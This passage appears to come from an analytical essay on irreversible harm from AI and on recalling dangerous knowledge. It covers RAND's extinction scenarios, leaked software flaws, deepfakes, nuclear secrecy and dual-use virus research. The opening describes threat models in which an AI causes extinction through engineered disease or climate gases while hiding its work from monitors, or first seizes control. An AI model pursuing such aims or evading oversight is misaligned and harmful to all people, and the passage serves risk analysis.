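Engineered disease was more plausible. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of germs could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves.

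The team also considered deliberate changes to the climate. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get them made without international monitors noticing.

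Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios it examined could happen by accident. An AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep going without people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records an argument that also involves the last condition. On this argument, powerful AI will depend on human infrastructure for some time, so if it brought down civilisation, it would stop working while some people survived. This is a reason to think extinction is less likely, but it does not rule out collapse.

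The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers would keep to three familiar methods. It also argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone directly, because conquerors usually kill only enough people to end resistance. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that gained control this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. One commenter answered that this changed the subject, since RAND had chosen to study methods of extinction, and that critics should name a method it had missed.

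The commenter is right about the study's scope, but the Observatory is right that the study leaves out the possibility that loss of control could come first and make extinction much easier later. The Dutch example supports both sides. The occupiers went on to murder most of the country's Jews, but foreign armies drove them out in 1945, which no outside army could do for the whole world. RAND's findings also give little comfort about irreversible harm in general, because a nuclear war that left a million survivors would not count as extinction under RAND's test but would still kill nearly everyone alive.

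### A cyberattack on a power grid

Most dangers that developers test for would fall far short of extinction, and many would cause both reversible and irreversible harm. In a hypothetical example, an attacker uses an AI model to find flaws in the software that controls an electricity grid, and cuts off power to five million people one night in January. Engineers restore full power after twelve days, but by then 600 people have died from cold, the loss of power to breathing machines at home, or fumes from generators run indoors.

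The attack's damage to the grid is reversible, but the deaths it causes are not. One event can cause several harms, so testers need to classify each harm separately. Khan and Prithula instead rank eleven broad categories of harm by irreversibility. They put damage to infrastructure second and call it partially reversible, but add that "loss of life can make it irreversible". They put physical and medical harm, which includes death, third. That category covers both broken wrists and deaths, which differ in reversibility, so its rank is of little use to a tester.

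The speed at which reversible damage is repaired can also affect how much irreversible harm follows. If most of the deaths occur after the third day, when batteries and fuel run out, engineers who restore the power in two days will prevent most of them. An attack that switches equipment off is therefore much less dangerous than one that destroys transformers which take months to replace, even if both cause the same blackout on the first night. A test that measures only whether a model can break into the control system does not capture that difference. It also cannot establish whether the attack would cross OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, because that depends partly on how many spare transformers the grid company keeps and how long the hospitals' generators can run.

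## Informational irreversibility: why copied knowledge cannot be recalled

Once strangers have copied a file, its owner cannot recall it, because the owner does not know where all the copies are and needs other people's cooperation to delete them. A grid company can replace a burnt-out transformer, by contrast, because it knows where the transformer was and can act alone.

### Why recall fails

Suppose a laboratory accidentally posts a document describing a dangerous method, and 1,000 people download it before anyone notices. Copying takes almost no effort, and because it leaves the original in place, the laboratory can't tell from its own files how many copies exist. Some readers then send the document to friends.

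If a laboratory releases a file describing a dangerous method, recalling it would require every holder to comply. The laboratory might trace many of them through its server's records and persuade nearly all of those to delete the file. The others may be abroad, anonymous or unwilling, and the people who most want to use the method have the most reason to keep the file. The laboratory also cannot check whether someone who deleted the file kept a second copy or remembers the main steps.

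Asking for copied information to be returned or deleted can make matters worse. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and study it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

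Even recalling every copy of a piece of knowledge may eventually fail to contain it, because somebody else may discover the same thing. This is especially likely when a new tool, such as a more capable AI model, makes the discovery easier for everyone at about the same time.

### The arithmetic of recall

If each of the 1,000 holders deletes the file with probability 0.99, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004 per cent. On average ten copies survive. For an even chance of complete recall, each holder would have to be about 99.93 per cent likely to comply. If the laboratory acted while only five people had the file, the chance of complete recall would be 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

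If 100 people each independently keep a secret with probability 0.99, the chance that it holds is about 37 per cent. If 0.99 is each person's reliability over a year, the secret has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten weeks, but only about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Secrecy is therefore much better at delaying the spread of information than at preventing it permanently.

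These figures assume that the holders act independently, which they rarely do. If all 1,000 copies sit in accounts at one storage company, that company could remove them all with a single decision, and the chance of success might be close to 99 per cent. Dependence can also make recall harder. For example, hundreds of holders might make backups on the same day after hearing about a lawsuit.

The average chance of deletion can also be 0.99 when 990 holders are certain to delete the file and ten are certain to keep it. The chance of complete recall is then zero, and those ten can make more copies. The 0.99 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for most leaks, but a recall that depends on many strangers will fail unless they are almost perfectly reliable or somebody controls all the copies.

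### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Part of his typology sorts these hazards by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs to cause harm. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough, as with the first nuclear bomb.

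Data is easier to control than ideas. A long genetic sequence has to be stored somewhere, and a search may find it, but an idea that fits into one sentence can pass from person to person without leaving a file to delete.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent idea, even if it is already public. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the best candidates shortens that search. This weakens a common defence of AI models, that they only repeat what is already in a library. A model that picked the three most dangerous papers out of 100,000 would reveal no secret but could still save an attacker months of reading. Developers face the same problem when they publish their safety tests, because a detailed account of society's worst vulnerabilities is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

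Bostrom's typology of information hazards is a limited guide to testing because it catalogues the ways information can cause harm without estimating how common or serious they are. His definition of these hazards also covers only true information, so it excludes fake images, which can be just as hard to recall.

### Out, usable and harmful

People who call a leak irreversible may mean that the information is out, that someone can use it, or that harm will follow. The information may be out permanently even if it never causes harm.

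Even when information cannot be recalled, a countermeasure can prevent the harm. If thieves publish a list of passwords, users can make it worthless by changing them. A lack of materials or skills can also prevent harm. Someone with a nuclear bomb design still needs the nuclear fuel, and often tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn in person and by practice because written instructions do not convey it. Disputes about withholding biology papers are partly about how much a reader could do with the text alone. Information can also go out of date, as a stolen plan of troop positions does once the troops move.

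The permanence of a leak still matters because even a small annual risk accumulates. Suppose a published method gives a 10 per cent chance each year that some malicious group learns to use it, and a 20 per cent chance that such a group then succeeds in doing serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 2 per cent each year and, if nothing changes, about 45 per cent over thirty years. Defenders can lower either probability, for example with better safeguards on materials, but they have to keep doing so for as long as the method would work.

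The chance that someone can use the leaked information may also rise. A method too hard for any amateur today may become practical when an AI model can explain the difficult steps. Testers should therefore date any assessment that a leak is harmless and repeat it when models improve.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs roughly 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server.

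A few people had known about one of the flaws for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer found the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team suspected that an attack was possible but found no way to carry one out, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled because every option had serious drawbacks. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. Information that had seemed unusable in 2024 could now be used in an attack, and the Foundation could no longer assume that no one else would find it.

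The Foundation kept the flaws secret while its developers prepared a fix, which it gave in advance to some companies that distribute PHP or host many websites. The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks, until their reference numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the planned release. One of the people who posted them did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, and several other people were leaking too.

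Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. The firm deleted it, but copies kept circulating, and the Foundation believes they helped others develop attacks faster. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, also reports an accusation that the software company Chainguard released the fix early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

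The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. The first attempted attacks had already come on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), so at least one attacker had either obtained the secret or found the flaws independently. Attempts soon ran into the millions, but as of 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The following week, the security analyst Sanabria judged that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. Two security firms apparently had working ones but had not released them.

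By 28 October, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that intruders had compromised 24 firewalls in an operation across four countries. An early November headline on *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the attack as "ravag[ing]" servers, much stronger language than most accounts used. Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

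Whittaker gives part of the credit to the secrecy, which let the largest hosting companies install the fix before most attackers knew about the flaws, and part to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Nobody can say how much damage the same leak would have done without a patch, and the next flaw may be easier to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The modest damage does not settle that question, because the alarm was one reason people installed the fix so quickly.

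Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they dealt with the problem. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never be patched, and a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running PHP versions that the developers no longer update. In late November, researchers disclosed a related flaw that reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). The knowledge of how to attack PHP is out permanently, and it will become less useful only as quickly as people replace old servers and fix new flaws.

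Once people have downloaded an AI model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone replace the old one. Even if the weights never leak, some of the model's abilities can spread through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video, usually made with AI, that shows a real person in a sexual situation. Suppose a man makes one from a colleague's holiday photograph and sends it to a group chat of forty people. Several save it, and one posts it with her name on a public website.

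Defenders had time to act between the leak of the PHP flaws and their use. With the image, they have hardly any time, because viewing it takes no special skill or materials. The harm begins as soon as the first person opens the image and grows with each new viewer.

There is also no equivalent of a patch for the image. The PHP fix changed the servers under attack without changing what the attackers knew, but the woman in the image cannot change her face. The image goes out of date slowly, if at all, so she may still be recognisable ten years later, when a prospective employer searches for her name.

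Proving that the image is fake would help protect her reputation, but only among people who hear the correction and believe it. It would not undo the humiliation, which does not depend on anyone thinking the image is real. Bostrom's restriction to true information therefore leaves out an important kind of lasting harm.

Websites can remove the copies they host, and search engines can stop linking to them. Services such as StopNCII let a person create a digital fingerprint of an image and share it with participating companies, which can then look for matching copies without receiving the image. These services cannot reach copies on private devices or on sites that do not take part.

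Partial recall is more useful here than it would be for a weapon method. If 990 of 1,000 copies of the method disappear, the remaining ten may be enough for a catastrophe. Removing 990 copies of the image, including the ones that are easiest to find, could spare the woman most of its future viewers. The harm is irreversible in that nobody can restore her earlier privacy, but quick removal can still prevent much of it.

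She can never confirm that the last copy is gone, though, and may live with that uncertainty for the rest of her life. Even if every copy were gone, anyone with an ordinary photograph of her and a suitable AI model could make a new image. The most effective protection is therefore to stop models from producing such images, which a developer can do only by testing for the ability and adding safeguards before release.

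## Has dangerous nuclear weapons knowledge been contained or lost?

Since 1939, physicists and governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons knowledge from their rivals. This long record makes nuclear weapons a good test of the claim that the release of knowledge can never be reversed. Rivals stole or rediscovered most of the early secrets within a decade. But the United States later lost the knowledge of how to make part of one of its warheads, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than President Kennedy feared in 1963.

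### The physicists' self-censorship

In January 1939, news spread among physicists that uranium atoms can split and release energy, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that this would lead to a bomb and that Germany might build it first. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately instead of publishing them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' letters and later interviews, shows that the plan nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with a majority. Niels Bohr, several leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington also agreed.

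The French group, led by Frédéric Joliot, refused to join the pact. They doubted that everyone would keep it, and anyone who broke it would get the credit and perhaps the research money. A mistaken press release also made them think the main result was already public in America. They published in April 1939, and their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which both began official research. One group's refusal was enough to defeat a plan that almost everyone else supported, much as one surviving copy is enough to defeat an attempt to recall information.

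Attitudes changed after the war began. In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that American journals send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee would show sensitive papers to only a few people and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The editors agreed as German troops were overrunning France. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, without any order from the government. It came too late to stop a letter in the June issue of the *Physical Review*. In the letter, two Berkeley physicists reported the first step towards plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb, without having noticed the connection with fission.

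Weart thinks the silence may have hindered Germany. Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists concluded from their own measurements that it was unsuitable and relied on heavy water instead, but they never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

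*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes the physicist Werner Heisenberg's postwar claim that Germany rejected graphite because of a faulty experiment by his colleague Walther Bothe. Park and colleagues reanalysed the measurements and translated the German reports. They found that the American figures were wrong too, and that the German army knew by February 1942 that impurities had affected Bothe's result. The army still rejected graphite because it thought purer graphite was practically impossible to make. American scientists had found a manufacturer with an exceptionally pure raw material from Pennsylvania, and their government gave the work its highest wartime priority. Germany did not even have enough coke, the usual raw material for graphite, to make its steel.

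The censorship of Fermi's figure probably made little difference to Germany. The Germans would have learned from the figure that graphite could work, but they would still have needed the raw material. They might have looked harder for a better source in 1940, so nobody can rule out that the censorship helped. But by 1942 the army was unwilling to pay for research that would not produce results soon, and publishing the figure would hardly have changed that.

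Withholding research may also have alerted the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British, American and German journals had stopped publishing on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, he concluded that scientists in those countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### Soviet espionage

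Stalin's spies gave him better information than the scientific journals did. A British report that judged a bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that nobody acted on it at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The most valuable information came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Fuchs passed on a description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on that description in August 1949.

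Estimates of how much time the spies saved vary. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view that they shortened the Soviet programme by months or even years, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, gives a minimum of 18 months. The committee reasoned that the American project would have been at least that far ahead if its scientists had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. It accepted that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies.

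These figures also suggest that perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet programme, which took four years from Hiroshima to its first test, by perhaps one or two years. Access to uranium mattered about as much. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. A search party had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

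The American government did not know about every leak. The congressional study named four people whose secret knowledge had reached the Soviet Union, but it missed Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos who passed on information about the bomb between 1944 and 1946. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that Seborer's role stayed hidden for 70 years.

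### The Smyth Report and the Nth Country Experiment

The American government also published a good deal of nuclear knowledge itself. In August 1945, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account of the project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The report described the basic science, the organisation of the work and even the physicists' attempts at self-censorship. It was meant to let citizens debate atomic policy and to show the project's scientists what they were free to discuss.

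The Smyth Report left out most of the engineering. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the Manhattan Project's real secrets. But rival governments could learn from the report which general approaches had worked, and they already knew from the bombings that a bomb was possible. Removing a small detail after publication could also draw attention to it. The army's first printing mentioned an unexpected problem in running reactors, and the later commercial edition dropped the sentence. The Russian translation included it, so the Soviet editors had evidently compared the two editions.

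By the 1960s, American officials wanted to know how much protection the remaining secrets gave. In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment. The name referred to any further country that might build nuclear weapons. Livermore asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. David Dobson and Robert Selden finished the work in 1967, after a third physicist, David Pipkorn, left. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment on paper, and experienced staff replied with the probable results.

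Livermore concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. James Frank, a veteran of the wartime project, told Dobson and Selden that their weapon was comparable to the Hiroshima bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Nth Country Experiment*.

The experiment showed that keeping the basic design secret no longer gave much protection against trained physicists, but it did not show that the two participants could have built a bomb. They produced no plutonium or enriched uranium, machined no parts and ran no experiments of their own. Because staff supplied them with imaginary results, they also avoided the botched measurements and broken equipment that take up much of a real programme. To build a bomb, a poor country would have needed an industry as well as trained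 physicists.

### The *Progressive* case

In March 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to secrets and had pieced the article together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The judge, Robert Warren, granted the injunction in *United States v. The Progressive*, partly because the harm from publication might be irreversible. Wrongly stopping the article would restrict the magazine's freedom but still let it publish later, whereas he feared that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would leave all rights with little value.

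The order bound only the magazine and people acting with it. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them by mistake. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter that covered much of the same material, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

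Warren's comparison of the two mistakes was reasonable, but it assumed that the injunction could prevent the worse one. Other people could reach similar conclusions from the same public material, so the court could only delay publication, which it did for about six months. The lawsuit also drew attention to the article and implied that Morland had got important things right. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, which requires much more than the information it contained.

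### The argument that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

All these episodes concern explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that a weapons programme also needs tacit knowledge, which only people with the right experience have. If the last experienced weapons designers died without training successors, a later government would still have the physics textbooks but would have to relearn much of the craft. To that extent, Mackenzie and Spinardi argue, people could uninvent the bomb.

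Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with American weapons designers. The physicists who planned the wartime project thought designing a bomb would be easy once they had the material, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, Stalin's full support and Fuchs's description of the American bomb, but still took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer, despite help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and produced a significantly different bomb.

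Mackenzie and Spinardi also asked whether computers had replaced the designers' skill. By the 1990s, a program for simulating nuclear explosions could contain a million lines of code. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that the programs still needed human judgement. At most a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of the work, and many were retiring.

Dennis also cites Livermore, which opened in 1952 with access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this help did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

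### Fogbank

The United States has since lost some of its own weapons knowledge by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. American factories made Fogbank in the 1980s, but when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set out to refurbish the W76, it needed more and could no longer make it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left the agency.

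The Herald's *US forgot how to make Trident missiles* reports that the government had also demolished the old factory in the 1990s and had to build another. In March 2007 engineers thought they had a workable process, but the material failed its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The NNSA made the problem an agency priority that September and found a method about a year later. GAO put the cost of dealing with the production problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead, which the NNSA had planned for September 2007, slipped to September 2008.

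Better records might not have been enough, because the original makers did not know everything that needed recording. Los Alamos later explained that the material's quality depended on one feature of their process that they had not understood.

Other observers put more of the blame on management. The Arms Control Association attributes the delay to an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected when a newspaper treated the episode as proof that American nuclear expertise was eroding, saying the evidence did not support so broad a conclusion. GAO's findings fit both accounts. The knowledge had been lost, but the NNSA also knew that Fogbank was a risk and failed to carry out its plan for dealing with it.

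Fogbank shows that weapons knowledge can disappear within about twenty years, even inside a rich government that wants to keep it, and that a motivated organisation can recover it quickly. The NNSA had advantages that a government starting from nothing would lack, including old warheads to examine, a large scientific staff and the certainty that the material could exist.

### Objections to uninvention

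Dennis agrees that tacit knowledge matters but thinks that others can recreate it if it is lost, so its absence only slows a programme down. A newcomer without it will fail more often, spend more and take longer. But if a country makes the bomb a priority and has enough money, enough time and a civilian nuclear industry, it will be hard to stop, as North Korea was.

The Soviet and British delays are also weaker evidence than they seem. Stalin's engineers had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and production problems closed their first plutonium reactor for a year. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the huge effort that plutonium required, but the four-year total does not show how much of that time was spent acquiring bomb-making skill. Livermore's designers were deliberately trying weapons unlike those of Los Alamos, so their failures do not show that copying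 an existing weapon is hard.

Skills can also move from people into machines. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that only a few gifted technicians could once make work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it, and a new user needs only to learn to operate the machine. If weapons engineers' skills were built into machines in the same way, it would matter much less when one generation retired.

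MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude weapon reasonably quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did this. A navy that wants a light, reliable warhead needs every refinement, including Fogbank, while a government or group that wants to destroy one city does not. If weapons knowledge were forgotten, people would lose the ability to build the most advanced weapons long before they lost the ability to build crude ones, which could still destroy a city.

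A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, which also includes materials and institutions. If rebuilding took ten years instead of one, inspectors would have much longer to notice and other governments much longer to respond. Whether the knowledge counted as lost would then depend on how long a government could wait for a bomb.

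### Why there are only nine nuclear-armed countries

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 if diplomacy failed. His warning helped prompt the efforts that kept it from coming true. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

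Secrecy about basic design cannot explain much of this, since two inexperienced physicists had worked out a design despite it by 1967. Secrecy about how to produce fissile material probably mattered more. Pakistan's programme relied on enrichment technology that A. Q. Khan had learned while working for the European company Urenco. Khan later offered Libya a complete system for making weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

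Control of materials has been a partial substitute for secrecy. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can often see. Governments can count the material, block the sale of equipment for making it, and sabotage or bomb the plants, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981. By its defeat in 1991, Iraq had bought a lot of equipment but had not produced enough material for one bomb. Governments can also destroy material that already exists. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. No similar programme could have removed the knowledge of how to make a bomb from everyone who had it.

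Efforts to control nuclear materials have also failed at times. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime American project, tried to keep the world's uranium under Western control. As Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. His estimate covered only known deposits, and the Soviet Union then found large new ones in the part of Germany it occupied and eventually got all the uranium it needed.

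Japan has tonnes of plutonium from its power stations and has had the engineers to build a bomb with it for decades, so neither secrecy nor a shortage of material explains why it has none. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked towards a weapon and stopped. Their governments decided that they were safer without one, in some cases because the United States promised to defend them or threatened to withdraw its support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made that choice easier, because inspections gave countries that renounced the bomb some confidence that their neighbours were doing the same.

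Nobody can say exactly how much choice, control of materials and secrecy each limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because the same countries often faced export controls, treaty obligations and American pressure at once. But the cases suggest that choice mattered most, roughly speaking, since most of the rich countries that could have built a bomb decided not to. Control of materials came second, and explains much of the delay in countries that wanted a bomb and struggled to get one. Secrecy mattered least because it mainly delayed programs, often by a year or two, and all three failed to stop North Korea.

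This makes the nuclear record less reassuring for dangers that need no rare material, such as leaked methods for attacking computers.

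## Has dangerous knowledge in biology and cryptography been contained or recalled?

Biologists and cryptographers don't need materials as rare as plutonium. Anyone with a computer can run a cipher, and ordinary universities have most of the equipment used in a virus laboratory. Governments can restrict who keeps dangerous pathogens, but there is no equivalent of the enrichment plants that nuclear inspectors monitor, so containment depends more on whether anyone can hold back the knowledge.

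### Virus papers from 2001 to 2018

Around 2000, Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues accidentally engineered a mouse virus that killed mice that should have survived it. Two committees had reviewed the proposal, and the team had told them that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. The team showed its results on a conference poster in September 2000 and consulted the Australian defence department before publishing the full paper, according to the blog emptywheel. The paper came out in early 2001, and critics accused the team of showing terrorists a way round smallpox vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists describes a second wave of publicity that autumn, after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Alistair Ramsay, a member of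 the team, later told Physiology News that going public would still have been right after the anthrax attacks, because society needed the warning.

In 2005 American scientists rebuilt the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Shortly before the papers appeared, the US health secretary asked the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them, and the board voted unanimously for publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published even if the board had objected, unless the government classified the work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called it "extremely foolish" to put the virus's full genetic sequence in a public database, where it remains.

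The board took the opposite view in December 2011. Two teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The NSABB feared bioterrorism and accidents, so it recommended removing details from both papers, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to cut the details if the US government found a way to share them with scientists who needed them. Officials had not found a way by March 2012, when the board met again.

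NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members at that meeting voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. They still saw a danger of misuse, but said that new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation", MDedge reported. Both papers were out by the end of June, after the board had delayed them by about half a year. Like the Australians, Fouchier had told colleagues about his results before he faced the question of secrecy, describing them at a conference before the board gave its first advice.

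The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories officially keep the virus. A Canadian team led by David Evans later recreated horsepox, a related virus that scientists believed extinct in nature, as a possible basis for a vaccine. Critics said the work made it easier for someone to recreate smallpox without access to either laboratory. Evans replied that the world had to accept that such work was possible and plan for it. Two journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own committee reviewed the risk of misuse. Rejection by one or two journals does little to contain such work when researchers can submit it to another.

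No known attack has used any of these four results. That is weaker evidence for openness than it may seem, because a government with a secret weapons programme would probably not disclose that a paper had helped it.

### The botulinum sequence

In 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health went further than any of the virus researchers by publishing a discovery without the genetic sequence. The team had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, in bacteria from a sick infant. Available antitoxins did not seem to work against it. The team consulted several federal agencies before publishing. The health reporter Helen Branswell found that the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had made an exception to its usual rules and planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Fouchier asked why the team had not waited for the antitoxin before publishing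 anything.

The new toxin was less dangerous than the Californians had thought. Government scientists published its sequence in December 2014, and six months later researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that an existing antitoxin blocked the toxin completely. The study's first author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the Californians had used an older and weaker product, according to CIDRAP.

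The sequence stayed secret for about fourteen months, until the people who released it had good reason to think this was safe, so the secrecy achieved its aim. But the Californians had also been slow to share the bacteria. The CDC first asked for them in 2011 and received them in January 2014, NPR (2014) reported, and an army scientist complained of losing more than two years of work on defences. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the team for withholding the sequence from the public but thought vetted researchers should have received it in confidence. Those researchers had to work out the sequence again from the bacteria. Under Keim's proposal, scientists might have discovered much sooner that there was little need for secrecy.

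### Mirror life

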